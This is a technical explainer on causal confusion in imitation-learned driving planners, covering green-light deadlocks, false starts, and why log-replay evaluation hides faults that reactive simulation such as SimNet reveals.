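# Causal confusion in imitation-learned driving planners: the green-light deadlock and why log replay hides it

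## What goes wrong at the green light

The planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. Many planners learn to do this from recordings of human drivers, and some wrongly learn to start at traffic lights when nearby vehicles start, instead of when the light turns green. *SimNet* (Bergamini, Ye et al., 2021) was the first paper to report this.

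Suppose the ego vehicle, the one the planner drives, is first in line at a red light on a two-lane approach to a junction. One car has stopped behind it and another beside it. The light turns green and the junction is empty, but neither of the other cars moves, because the driver alongside is looking at a phone and the driver behind is blocked by the ego vehicle. A human driver in the ego vehicle would set off. The planner instead keeps returning a path that ends where it begins, and the ego vehicle is still there when the light turns red again.

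When the scene is run again with the car alongside pulling away on green, the ego vehicle pulls away a moment later and crosses the junction at a normal speed. Anyone who saw only this run would find nothing wrong with the planner.

The first run is a *green-light deadlock*. The ego vehicle stays at a green light with a clear road because it is waiting for a neighbour (a nearby vehicle ahead, behind or in the next lane) to move, and none does. The term "deadlock" fits best when the only neighbour is the car behind, because each vehicle then needs the other to go first. The opposite error is a *false start*, in which the ego vehicle moves off at a red light because a neighbour moves, for instance when a green arrow releases the turning lane beside it. Both are forms of *causal confusion*, which occurs when a learned policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of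 on what causes it. Another form is the inertia problem, where a stopped vehicle stays stopped because, in the training data, being stopped predicts staying stopped. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) aims to fix this problem.

### Why it matters

A vehicle that stands through a green light blocks everyone behind it. In June 2026, Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* described a woman who sat through ten green cycles behind two driverless Waymo taxis, with a line of cars behind her, before she called 911. Such a standstill has many possible causes, so the case illustrates the symptom without establishing that causal confusion produced it. The harm is greater when an ambulance is stuck in the queue. Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, reported that US federal regulators were pressing developers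 over driverless cars that obstruct emergency services.

A car that stays stopped at a green light may also be hit from behind, because the driver behind expects it to go and may already have released the brake. Bergamini and colleagues treat this kind of rear collision in simulation as a real mistake by the planner, not an artefact of the test.

A false start is more dangerous, because it puts the vehicle into cross traffic. In October 2025 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that requires an attentive human. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists six crashes in which a car using the system entered a junction against a red light, four of them with injuries. At least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop. A false start would look the same from the outside, but the regulator had not established why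 the cars moved, so the crashes are not evidence that neighbouring vehicles prompted them to move.

### What a planner takes in, puts out and learns

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a planner with human-readable inputs. A perception system turns the sensor data into a stack of top-down images showing the road map, the speed limits, the intended route, the ego vehicle's box and past positions, and the boxes of other road users over a short recent period. Traffic lights appear as a grey level along the centre of each lane, brightest for red, intermediate for yellow, and darker for green or unknown. When a light changes to green, the line along the lane therefore darkens, and when a neighbouring vehicle departs, its box shifts from one image to the next.

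Other planners take a list of road users with position, heading, speed and size, or work directly from camera images, where the signal is a small patch of colour. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) writes the camera-based kind as a mapping, π: (I, M, E) → τ, from sensor inputs I, map information M and the ego vehicle's own state E to a planned trajectory τ. Some systems output steering and throttle directly, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that trajectories have become the dominant output in research. A separate controller turns the trajectory into steering and acceleration, and a moment later the planner produces a new one. Standing still is also a trajectory, one whose points all lie in the same place.

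The same survey finds that imitation of human or expert driving remains the main source of training signal, even though many systems now add others. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, training adjusts the planner π to make this sum small:

Σₜ ℓ(π(Xₜ), Aₜ)

Here Xₜ is the recorded inputs at moment t, Aₜ is what the human driver did next, and ℓ is some measure of the difference between that and the planner's output. Bansal and colleagues use a cross-entropy term for the vehicle's position (a penalty that grows as the network gives the true position less probability) and absolute differences for heading and speed. They also penalize collisions, among other things, because they found imitation alone insufficient. The imitation terms compare only the planner's output with the human's, so if both pull away, the penalty is low whether the planner was responding to the darkened line or the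 shifting box.

### Three ways to evaluate a planner

In *open-loop evaluation*, the planner receives the recorded inputs at each recorded moment and returns a trajectory, but it never controls the car. The test measures how far that trajectory deviates from the one the human drove. nuPlan, a widely used benchmark built from 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities, scores its open-loop task only on such deviations. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) lists its metrics as average and final errors in position and heading, plus a miss rate.

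In *closed-loop evaluation*, the planner drives a simulated vehicle, and its actions change what it sees next. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of the loop, which runs ten times a second, as two updates. The ego vehicle's next state is C(π(m, x)), where the planner π reads the map m and the recent motion x of all the vehicles, and a controller C carries out the plan. The neighbours' next states are F(m, x), where F is a traffic model. In this *reactive simulation*, the ego vehicle's actions affect what its neighbours do next, because x includes the ego vehicle. *Log replay* replaces F(m, x) with the recorded positions, so the ego vehicle has no influence on its neighbours. They leave when they did in the recording, even if something is in their way.

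nuPlan's reactive task simulates traffic with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead. Both closed-loop tasks check whether the planner causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives against the traffic or fails to make progress. The progress check multiplies the rest of the score by zero or one, so a run that fails it scores zero for that scenario. Such a rule can penalise a deadlock only if the deadlock happens during the test.

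Suppose we run the faulty planner through each kind of test, using a recording of the second run above, in which everyone left promptly on green.

| Evaluation | What happens in the scene | What the test records |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | The inputs show the car alongside leaving and, soon after, the ego vehicle's own recorded departure. The planned path agrees with the human's, except perhaps in the first instants after green. | A small position error |
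| Log replay | The car alongside leaves on schedule and the ego vehicle follows it. If it follows too late, the car behind drives into it without braking. | A normal departure, or a rear collision |
| Reactive simulation | The car behind waits, because the ego vehicle blocks it. If the car alongside stays as well, nothing moves. | No progress; some tests call this error *passiveness* |

The "if" in the last row matters because an IDM vehicle with a green light and an empty lane accelerates on its own, and the planner takes a car doing so alongside as its cue to start. Some simulators also combine replay with reaction. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep each vehicle on its recorded path and speed until the ego vehicle or another vehicle blocks it, and only then does an IDM rule make it brake. In such a simulation, the car behind would wait for the ego vehicle, but the car alongside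 would still leave at its recorded time, so the planner would look sound even though the traffic is reactive. To expose the fault, the tester has to remove the car alongside or hold it still.

"Closed-loop" can describe tests with or without neighbours that respond to the ego vehicle. In two of the seven closed-loop benchmarks that Peng and colleagues compare, the neighbours do not respond. Guan and colleagues use "log replay" for open-loop testing, but in this report it always means a closed loop with replayed neighbours. *DriveE2E* (2025) avoids this confusion by describing tests by what controls the other vehicles and where the ego vehicle's observations come from.

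Researchers who know the limits of log replay still choose it for its advantages. *DriveE2E* uses it because the neighbours' movements are real and every run is repeatable. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains with reactive neighbours but tests with replayed ones, on the grounds that a reactive test would mix the planner's performance with the accuracy of the traffic model. That is a fair reason to use replay for ranking planners under the same conditions, but replay is the wrong choice for detecting a fault that appears only when the neighbours depart from their recorded movements.

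### When a neighbour's movement is a proper reason to start

Human drivers take other vehicles into account when they set off, so reacting to neighbouring vehicles is not in itself a fault in a planner. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) provides terms for describing the fault. It divides what a policy observes into *causes*, which influence the expert's action, and *nuisance variables*, which do not but may still correlate with it. Its example is a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, mistaking an effect of braking for its cause.

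At the junction, the car behind is more like the dashboard light than the car alongside is. In the recording, the car behind left largely because the ego vehicle had left, but the car alongside and the human driver both responded to the same green signal, and neither caused the other to go.

A variable is a cause of the expert's action, rather than a nuisance variable, if changing it alone would change what the expert does. By this test, whether a neighbouring vehicle's movement is a proper reason to start at a green light depends on the ego vehicle's place in line. When the ego vehicle is second, a good driver waits while the lead vehicle (the neighbour directly ahead) stands still and starts once it moves. A planner that ignored the lead vehicle's movement would hit it. When the ego vehicle is first and the road is clear, a good driver starts whether or not the cars alongside and behind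 move, so their movement is a spurious reason to start.

Even if a lead vehicle rolls forward on red, the ego vehicle may only close the gap up to the stop line and must not enter the junction.

In two situations, a planner has some reason to take cues from other vehicles at a green light. A car that stays stopped beside the ego vehicle may be hiding a pedestrian, so a careful driver might hesitate, though not for a whole green phase. When the signal is out of sight or perception has failed to read it, other vehicles' movement is evidence of its colour. Bansal and colleagues' encoding gives green and unknown lights the same shade, so a network with those inputs has some reason to use that evidence. A fair test for the deadlock therefore needs a visibly clear road and a signal that reaches the planner correctly as green.

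No amount of recorded driving can separate the proper reasons for an action from the spurious ones if the two always occur together. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) therefore uses physics and geometry, rather than statistics of the data, to distinguish them. At a traffic light, the lead vehicle occupies the space the ego vehicle needs, while the cars beside and behind the ego vehicle do not. The planner has to treat the same movement by the same kind of vehicle as decisive in one position and irrelevant a few metres to the side.

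## How recorded driving teaches a planner to watch its neighbours

At an ordinary green light, everything that is going to move does so within a few seconds, so recordings contain little evidence of which event the human driver was waiting for. The causal graph below shows this problem. Each arrow means that changing the event on its left would change the event on its right.

- light turns green → human driver starts
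- light turns green → lead vehicle starts → human driver starts
- light turns green → car alongside starts
- human driver starts → following vehicle starts

When the ego vehicle is first in line, there is no lead vehicle and the second line drops out.

The car alongside and the human driver move together because both respond to the traffic light, not because either influences the other. Statisticians call such a shared cause a confounder. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the dashboard brake light in a similar way: a hazard on the road makes the expert brake and also turns on the brake light. The shared cause ought to be easier to find at a junction, since the signal is normally among the planner's inputs, but training can still miss it.

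### Why the training loss does not pick out the cause

Behavioural cloning can at best recover p(A | X), the probability of the human's action A given the inputs X as they occurred in the recordings. To avoid a deadlock, the planner needs p(A | do(X)), the probability of that action if somebody set the inputs directly, for instance by holding the neighbours still under a green light. The training loss contains no term for this second probability. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that predicts it correctly for every intervention must have the right causal graph.

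A toy planner shows what follows. Let L be 1 when the light is green, N be 1 when a chosen neighbour is moving, and A be 1 when the human drives; each is 0 otherwise. The planner's output is a weighted average of the two cues:

π = wL + (1 − w)N

Training picks the weight w that gives the smallest sum of squared errors. In every frame where L and N are equal, w cancels out, so only the frames where they differ have any influence. Call a the number of those frames in which the light matches what the human did, and b the number in which the neighbour matches. The part of the loss that depends on w is then

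a(1 − w)² + bw²

which is smallest at w = a / (a + b).

If the light and the neighbour never differ, a and b are both zero and every value of w fits the data equally well. What the planner does beside a stationary neighbour then depends on accidents of training, such as the network's random starting weights. If they do differ, the cue that matched the human more often gets more weight, whether or not it was the cause. Doubling the amount of similar driving doubles both a and b, so w doesn't change. A real network can learn delays and exceptions that this average cannot represent, but it too can learn only from the frames where the cues disagree.

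Testing on held-out recordings does not expose the problem, because a and b occur there in the same proportion as in the training data. De Haan and colleagues therefore distinguish causal confusion from overfitting in a 2018 workshop version of their paper. An overfitted network has memorised details that do not recur in new data, whereas a causally confused one relies on a real correlation that does recur as long as the expert is driving.

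The graph shows where the correlation breaks once the planner takes over. The following vehicle moves only after the ego vehicle has moved, so a planner that hesitates removes the cue it has learned to use. The car alongside does not depend on the ego vehicle, so that correlation breaks only when the other driver behaves unusually, and the resulting fault is rarer and harder to reproduce.

### More information, worse driving

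In a thought experiment, de Haan and colleagues compare the network that brakes at the dashboard light with a second network of identical design that sees the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error, but only the second drives well on the road, even though it has less information. The researchers regard this pattern, in which extra input makes the policy worse, as the telltale symptom of causal confusion.

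They then produced the symptom on purpose. Their tasks were MountainCar, where a weak engine has to rock a car up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In each task they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded it, and trained two imitators on the same recordings. One imitator also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number in the input or, in the Atari games, as a small digit drawn on the screen. The other received random noise in place of the extra number or, in the Atari games, the unaltered screen. Experts tend to repeat their actions from one moment to the next, so the previous action predicts the current one well without causing it.

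Both imitators reached nearly zero error on held-out recordings, but they performed differently when they had to act. Without the previous action as an input, the imitator approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew. With it, the imitator needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. The 2019 preprint by de Haan and colleagues reports scores of 15.0 without the previous action and −4.0 with it in Pong, 39.5 and 30.5 in Enduro, and 80.9 and 24.8 in UpNDown. In Pong, the imitator that saw the previous action had the lower error on held-out recordings, so anyone using that error to choose between the two would have picked the worse player. The workshop version adds Walker2d, a two-legged robot, where the imitator that saw the previous action did not improve at all with more data.

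The misleading input in all these tasks was planted deliberately. The paper also cites a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V, where nobody had tampered with the inputs. Two networks of the same design learned from overhead images, one with the car's past positions and one without. The network with the history predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better) but drove about half as far. It averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38, and 2.94 interventions against 1.30. Results varied widely around these averages, so the ratios are rough, but the network with the history did worse on all three driving measures. The misleading input here was the car's own past motion, which belongs to the inertia problem, and none of the experiments tested neighbouring vehicles. The experiments establish the mechanism, but its application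 to neighbours rests on the graph and on the driving failure that Bergamini and colleagues later found.

In De Haan and colleagues' MountainCar experiment, statistical analysis of the recordings failed to separate causes from nuisances. They first measured how much information each input carried about the expert's action. The two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the planted nuisance carried 0.654, more than the first cause. They then applied a standard test of whether an input still adds information once the previous state and action are known. All three values fell almost to zero, and the nuisance kept the most, at 0.027 bits. The test fails because each state follows almost exactly from the one before, so even a true cause adds almost nothing new. The moment a traffic light changes does not follow from the previous frame, so this problem does not arise there, but each change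 takes up only one frame.

Letting candidate policies act did work. The researchers trained a single network to operate with any subset of its inputs hidden, tried different subsets in the environment, and kept those that earned the most reward. With the same demonstrations, this brought the Pong score with the digit on screen to 11.6, close to the 12.3 that the same kind of network reached on clean images.

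AI researchers still use the planted-cue design in driving. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) draws the previous moment's actions along the top of each camera image in the CARLA simulator, using a red circle for braking and arrows for steering and throttle. Planners also learn shortcuts when no cue is planted. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) tests a planner on altered scenes of a construction site blocking the lane. When the site was moved to the opposite lane, out of the planner's way, the planner still steered around it. It did not react when the cones were removed but the warning sign was left standing, so it had learned to respond to the cones and ignore the sign.

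Newer systems that reason in words have not solved this problem. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) calls shortcut learning an open challenge in end-to-end driving. It cites a benchmark, CausalDriveBench, on which models' accuracy at answering causal questions did not correlate with the accuracy of their planned paths. A planner that correctly explains that it should go on green may therefore still wait for the car alongside to move.

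### A queue, frame by frame

A neighbour can predict the human's start better than the light does, as an example with invented numbers shows. The ego vehicle is fourth in a queue, and the recording has ten frames per second. The first driver starts one second after the light turns green, and each later driver starts one second after the car ahead. The lead vehicle (the one directly ahead of the ego vehicle) therefore starts at three seconds and the ego vehicle at four.

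A planner that follows the rule "go when the light is green" differs from the human for the first four seconds of green, or 40 frames. One that follows "go when the lead vehicle moves" differs for 10 frames. The table adds two more rules, and the case in which the ego vehicle is first in line and starts one second after the light turns green. The table assumes that the car alongside holds the same place in its own queue and that its driver starts 0.3 seconds before or after the human in the ego vehicle.

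| Rule | Wrong frames, ego vehicle fourth | Wrong frames, ego vehicle first |
|---|---|---|
| Go when the light is green | 40 | 10 |
| Go when the lead vehicle moves | 10 | No lead vehicle |
| Go when the car alongside moves | 3 | 3 |
| Go when the following vehicle moves | 10 | 10 |

The rule based on the light does worst for the fourth car. It is right for the light to matter less behind a lead vehicle, but most cars in a queue have one, and in all of those recordings a planner lowers its error by giving little weight to a light that has just turned green and a lot to nearby movement. The car alongside scores best in both columns, although it doesn't cause the other cars to move.

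The formula for w gives the same result. When the ego vehicle is fourth in line, the light and the lead vehicle differ for 30 frames. The human waits throughout, so a = 0, b = 30 and the light gets no weight. When the ego vehicle is first in line, suppose the car alongside leaves 0.3 seconds after it. The light and that car differ for 13 frames. The human waits during 10 of them and drives during 3, so w = 3/13 ≈ 0.23. Compared with the following vehicle, the light gets a weight of one half, because it turns green ten frames before the human drives off and the following vehicle moves ten frames after.

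A planner that receives the light's recent history could learn to go one second after green, which would remove the constant part of the error in predicting a start from the light, but not the variation between drivers. If each driver's delay varies independently with a standard deviation of σ, the fourth car's start varies by 2σ relative to the light, because four delays add up. It varies by only σ relative to the lead vehicle, whose movement already reflects the delays of the drivers ahead. The light is the better cue for the first car, whose start varies by σ relative to the light and by about 1.4σ relative to the car alongside, because that car's driver has a separate delay.

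Recordings made from first place in line are therefore the ones that teach a planner to respond to the light rather than to its neighbours, and they are scarce. Suppose a car stops at 20 lights in an hour and is first in line at five of them. Even if its driver starts 0.3 seconds before the car alongside every time, the human drives on green beside a stationary neighbour in only 15 of the hour's 36,000 frames, at 10 frames per second.

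Starts with no other vehicle in sight, where the light is the only cue, are more common at quiet times. They may not help much, because a network can learn to follow the light when it is alone and its neighbours when other vehicles are present. Recordings in which a distracted driver alongside fails to move off are more useful. If that car stays put for five seconds after the ego vehicle leaves, then a = 50, b = 10 and the light's weight rises to 0.83. Even that weight overstates the benefit, because once the ego vehicle is rolling, its own past motion predicts the rest.

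### When the light is missing, wrong or faint

So far the example has assumed that the planner sees the light correctly. In the planner that Bergamini and colleagues tested in 2021, the input image showed a red light only by leaving out the lanes that the light controlled. When the light turned green, those lines appeared in the junction. A neighbour's departure showed up as a solid box moving over several frames. Bergamini and colleagues did not compare this encoding of the light with a stronger one, so how much it contributed to the fault is unknown.

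Many datasets do not record the colour of traffic lights. Of the seven large driving datasets that Karnchanachari and colleagues list, four have no traffic-light states. The widely used nuScenes dataset gives the position of each light but not its colour, so *Interaction-Based Trajectory Prediction Over a Hybrid Traffic Graph* (2020) had to mark every light's colour as unknown. A planner trained on such data can only use the surrounding traffic to learn when to start.

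The nuPlan dataset includes traffic-light states, but Karnchanachari and colleagues inferred them from vehicle movement. Their software labels a light green if vehicles are crossing the junction in the direction it controls, and red if vehicles in the approaching lane are stopped or slowing. If it finds no vehicles, it labels the light unknown. Because drivers take a moment to react, the software also shifts each change earlier by a fixed time. On about 1,000 hand-labelled frames, the method was right 68.7% of the time, compared with 66.4% for a camera-based detector not tuned to the data. The team reports that colour changes are the hardest to infer.

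This reverses an arrow in the graph, because the cars' movement determines the recorded light, whereas on the road the light determines when the cars move. The recorded light and the cars' movement then tend to agree by construction, which removes many of the disagreements that make up a, the only frames that could teach a planner to prefer the light. Errors in the recorded light near a change of colour do further damage, because those frames matter for learning when to start moving.

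The traffic-light states in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset come from cameras, and many are missing. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 360,000 scenes with signals and found 71.7% of the light states missing or unknown, mainly because the recording car's cameras capture only the lights for its own approach. Most of these gaps don't affect a planner trained on the recording car alone, but they do affect a model trained to imitate every vehicle in the scene. Some recorded states are also wrong. If all of them were correct, the red-light-running rate would be 15.7%. In one scene, several cars start from rest and cross the line while the record shows red.

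Yan and colleagues inferred the missing light colours from the movement of traffic and the standard rules about which movements may have green together. For example, a car that approaches the stop line at speed without braking implies a green light. Their corrected data imply a red-light-running rate of 2.9%. At a simulated junction where they knew the true colours, the method was right more than 96% of the time. It had the advantage of using data from one second into the future as well as the past, but the result still shows that the neighbours' movement carries much of the light's information. A network in training can exploit the same relationship.

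### What the human saw and the planner cannot

Human drivers also act on cues missing from recorded data. Ruan and Di (2022), in *Learning Human Driving Behaviors with Sequential Causal Imitation Learning*, point out that drivers watch the tail lights of the car in front and the turn signals of cars beside them, and that common highway datasets omit both. They construct a small example in which every quantity is 0 or 1. The expert always earns the full reward of 1, while an imitator that sees only the current state earns 0.5 on average, no better than guessing. In this example, the expert's action equals a value from the history that the imitator never receives, so no amount of data on the current state can help.

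*IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) calls this difference in perception the imitation gap and demonstrates it in a 13-by-13 maze. The expert always knew where the goal was and walked straight to it. The imitator could see the goal only from close by, so it needed to search, but it never learned to because the expert had never searched. Copying worked when the expert and imitator had the same limited view.

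At a junction, the human driver may notice that the cross street's signal has turned red or that the brake lights ahead have gone out. Nearby drivers notice the same things and start moving at the right moment. If the planner's inputs lack those cues but include the neighbours' movement, that movement stands in for the missing cause. Grislain and colleagues mention that a driver may also respond to a horn, which the planner's inputs don't include. At a green light, the horn usually comes from the car behind. If that car is also edging forward, the recording shows it moving before the ego vehicle starts.

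### Labels that contain the future

A planner outputs a path, so its training target at each moment is the path the human drove next. Near a light change, that target can include a start that nothing in the current input justifies. Suppose the ego vehicle is again first in line and starts moving one second after the light turns green. If each target covers two seconds, the targets for the last ten frames of red already include the car pulling away. If each covers eight seconds, the longest span over which nuPlan scores a planned path, the targets for the last 70 frames of red do.

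Chang, Kim and colleagues call this future leakage in *Event-Aware Relabeling for Addressing Future Leakage in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained a camera-based planner on about 2.6 million frames from MORAI, a simulator of Korean roads. The training targets included the driver's actions over the two seconds after each frame. At red lights, the planner's output wavered between actions, and sometimes the planner tried to accelerate.

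The paper does not examine which inputs prompted those attempts. A steady red light looks the same ten seconds before the change as one second before it, so a network can predict the coming start only from something else in the scene, such as cross traffic slowing down or a neighbour creeping forward in expectation of green. Training on such targets therefore encourages a network to treat a rolling neighbour as a sign that the light is about to change, which makes false starts more likely as well as deadlocks.

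When Chang and colleagues rewrote the labels so that the car stayed still until the light changed, the average driving score over ten scenarios rose from 72.99 to 87.18. This average does not isolate the effect at traffic lights, because the relabelling also covered stops unrelated to signals, and one of the largest gains, from 73.15 to 98.33, came on a roundabout. Their side-by-side comparison of outputs is better evidence about lights, because it shows the retrained planner staying still throughout the red phase.

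## The 2021 experiment that found the failure

Bergamini and colleagues found the green-light fault while building SimNet, a traffic simulator, at Level 5, the self-driving division of the ride-hailing company Lyft. They presented SimNet in 2021 at ICRA, a large robotics conference. To show how the simulator could be used, they let a planner drive in it. The planner failed to move far more often than under log replay, which they attributed to causal confusion.

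### A simulator learned from recordings

SimNet learns how traffic moves from 1,000 hours of driving logs, without a handwritten formula for vehicle motion. It treats traffic as a Markov process, which means that the next state of a scene depends only on the present one. The probability of a whole episode with states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on is then

p(s₁) · ∏ₜ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ)

where ∏ₜ multiplies the terms for all the steps. One neural network models the starting state, so SimNet can produce scenes that nobody has recorded. Another models the change from each state to the next.

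At each step, the program draws a top-down image of the scene around each neighbouring vehicle, and the network returns that vehicle's next position and heading. The program then moves the ego vehicle as the planner directs and draws the new scene. Since the ego vehicle appears in the images, a neighbour can brake for it or wait behind it.

Every neighbour in SimNet is therefore also an imitation-trained driver. SimNet's network learned to predict what a recorded vehicle did next in a given scene. The planner learned the same task with a different car at the centre of the image.

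Bergamini and colleagues scored the simulator on realism (how closely its vehicles match real ones) and reactivity (whether they respond to what the ego vehicle does). A good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other. In *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), which compares several learned traffic models, MTR followed the recordings less closely than CTG but had fewer collisions with an ego vehicle that departed from its recorded behaviour.

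Neither property shows whether simulated cars start when they should. A car that never leaves the stop line hits nobody, so it scores as well on collision count as a car that yields properly.

### The planner under test

The planner was a reimplementation in the style of ChauffeurNet, trained by behavioural cloning with perturbed trajectories. In the original method, Bansal and colleagues shift the car at the midpoint of a recorded stretch of driving by up to half a metre along each axis and turn it by up to 60 degrees. They then fit a smooth path through the shifted point to the original end. The planner learns from these examples to get back on course after a small error.

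Perturbation moves the ego vehicle but doesn't change the lights or the neighbours, so it creates no new cases in which a human drives off on green beside a stationary car. In the toy planner above, it can copy the frames that make up a and b, but there is no reason for their ratio to change, so the light's weight stays the same.

Bansal and colleagues also hid the ego vehicle's past positions in half of their training examples, because a network can otherwise "cheat" by extending the vehicle's past motion. For instance, the vehicle might stop at a stop sign only if it has already begun to slow down. With the past hidden, the network has to predict the vehicle's motion from the rest of the scene, which at a junction includes neighbouring vehicles as well as the light.

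The collision penalty doesn't resolve this either. It compares the planned positions with the recorded positions of other vehicles over the next two seconds. If the plan keeps the ego vehicle at the line while the recorded car behind drives through that spot, the penalty rises, which discourages standing still. But this happens only when the car behind is about to move, and in those frames a planner that reacts to nearby vehicles would soon set off anyway.

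The Waymo team checked whether the final planner responded to the right causes. It ran 20 scenarios with and without stop signs and 20 with and without other vehicles, and the planner behaved correctly in all of them. It also tested stopping at red lights. None of these tests combined a green light with stationary vehicles nearby, so it is unknown whether the original planner had the fault that the 2021 experiment found in the Level 5 reimplementation.

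### What the two simulations counted

Bergamini and colleagues ran the planner under log replay and then with SimNet driving the neighbouring vehicles. They based their finding on two error counts, one of which rose between the two tests while the other fell.

| Error | Log replay | SimNet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear collision | 60 | 2 | −58 |
| Passiveness | 32 | 124 | +92 |

The fall in rear collisions is due more to the surrounding cars than to the planner, because a SimNet car, unlike a replayed one, can stop behind an ego vehicle that starts late.

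Researchers from the same group have disagreed about what a rear collision under replay means. *DriverGym* (Kothari, Perone and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a sign of a passive planner. Its planner trained by reinforcement learning hit fewer cars in front and at the sides than its two imitation-trained planners did. But cars behind ran into it in 27 of 100 scenes on average, compared with 7 for the better imitation-trained planner. *CW-ERM* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also takes a drop in rear collisions as evidence of a less passive planner. But it reports a considerable regression when the researchers used rear collisions, along with other errors, to choose which training scenes to repeat. It attributes the regression to false positives, meaning collisions that occur only because replayed cars cannot react.

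Some, but not all, of the 92 extra passiveness cases in SimNet could therefore be errors that replay had already caught as rear collisions. The same late start would count as a rear collision when the car behind cannot brake and as passiveness when it can. Even if all 58 missing rear collisions became passiveness cases, 34 of the extra cases would remain, and all 60 rear collisions would still leave 32. This assumes that a run adds at most one to each count.

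Chance is also unlikely to explain the rise. If the two passiveness counts vary like independent random events, the standard error of their difference is √(32 + 124), or about 12.5, and the observed rise is more than seven times that.

Some of the 58 missing collisions may be deadlocks. In log replay, a planner that would have stood at the light for the whole green phase gets hit before anyone can see how long it would have waited. The deadlock is then recorded as a collision, of a type that testers are used to discounting.

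The SimNet paper does not define passiveness, so it is hard to say exactly what the 124 cases have in common. The closest thing to a definition is a metric in the software the group released, documented in *l5kit.cle.metrics module* by Woven Planet, the company that took over Level 5. The metric subtracts the ego vehicle's recorded speed from its simulated speed at every frame. The documentation suggests combining it with a range check to find runs in which the simulated car is consistently much slower. It is unclear whether the 2021 table used this metric. If it did, the count includes any ego vehicle that drove much slower than the human, even if it was crawling along an open road or waiting properly behind a stopped car.

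### Which neighbour the planner was watching

In the example that Bergamini and colleagues illustrate, a slight movement by the vehicle behind is enough to make the ego vehicle start. In the text, they claim more broadly that the planner fails to start when its neighbours are static.

The following vehicle is a surprising cue because, in the causal graph above, it moves in response to the human driver. One explanation is that impatient drivers edge forward before the car ahead has left.

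The following vehicle's movement may also reveal the ego vehicle's own. A car behind usually starts rolling a moment after the ego vehicle does, so in the recordings, when the follower is moving, the ego vehicle is usually already pulling away and will keep going. A network that sees little of its own past could use the follower's movement to infer its own speed. If so, the fault is a less obvious form of the inertia problem. Nobody has tested either explanation.

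Later papers tend to locate the cue in front of the ego vehicle. *CarPLAN* (2026) says that the planner PLUTO counters causal confusion with training scenes altered to remove the leading vehicle or give the traffic light the opposite colour. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the physics-based audit mentioned earlier, also describes PLUTO's remedy as dropping the leading vehicle, and neither description mentions the vehicle behind.

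A tester who relies on such summaries might vary only the lead vehicle and leave out the neighbouring vehicle in the original example. A lead vehicle's movement is a proper reason to start, so a planner that responds to it isn't necessarily faulty.

### How far the diagnosis holds

Bergamini and colleagues looked at scenes in which the ego vehicle stood at a green light among stationary neighbours, and concluded that it was waiting for them. They did not test this directly by holding the light constant and changing only the neighbours' movement.

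Inspecting scenes gives weak evidence here because the ego vehicle and its neighbours can influence each other. In SimNet, if the ego vehicle fails to start for any reason, the cars behind it also stand still. The scene would therefore look the same if the planner had misread the light, or if it had fallen into the inertia problem while ignoring its neighbours. The comparison with replay helps somewhat because the planner and its lights were the same in both conditions and only the neighbours' behaviour differed. This supports the claim that the neighbours matter, but it doesn't show which neighbour matters or how many of the 124 cases are deadlocks.

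The authors also report that SimNet's own vehicles share the fault. Two imitators can then wait for each other. Let e be 1 when the ego vehicle moves and n be 1 when the neighbour moves, and suppose that each starts one step after it sees the other moving:

eₜ₊₁ = nₜ and nₜ₊₁ = eₜ

If both start at 0, they stay at 0 however long the light is green. If an attentive human drives the car alongside instead, that driver follows the light, so n becomes 1 on green and the ego vehicle leaves one step later. The planner has the same fault in both cases, but the standstill appears only in the simulation.

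The outcome changes less when a human drives the car behind. That driver sees the green light but cannot drive through the ego vehicle, so n stays at 0 unless the driver creeps forward. A slight movement was enough in the illustrated case, so even a little creeping might get the ego vehicle moving. What a recorded standstill shows about the planner therefore depends on where the neighbour is.

| Neighbour that stays still in SimNet | What a human driver there would do on green | What the ego vehicle's wait says about the planner |
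|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle | Drive off | Nothing, because the ego vehicle has to wait |
| Car alongside | Usually drive off | If the road ahead is clear, the planner is at fault, though ordinary traffic would usually hide it |
| Following vehicle | Wait, perhaps creep forward or sound the horn | If the road ahead is clear, the planner is at fault, and the standstill could also happen on a real road |

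The 2021 count is hardest to interpret when the first car in a queue is a SimNet vehicle that fails to start. The ego vehicle behind it stands still, as a good driver would, but the human in the recording crossed the junction long before. Under any measure that compares the two, the planner counts as passive. The single passiveness total, 124, doesn't separate such cases from the others, so it is neither an estimate of how often the planner would block a real junction nor a count of its mistakes.

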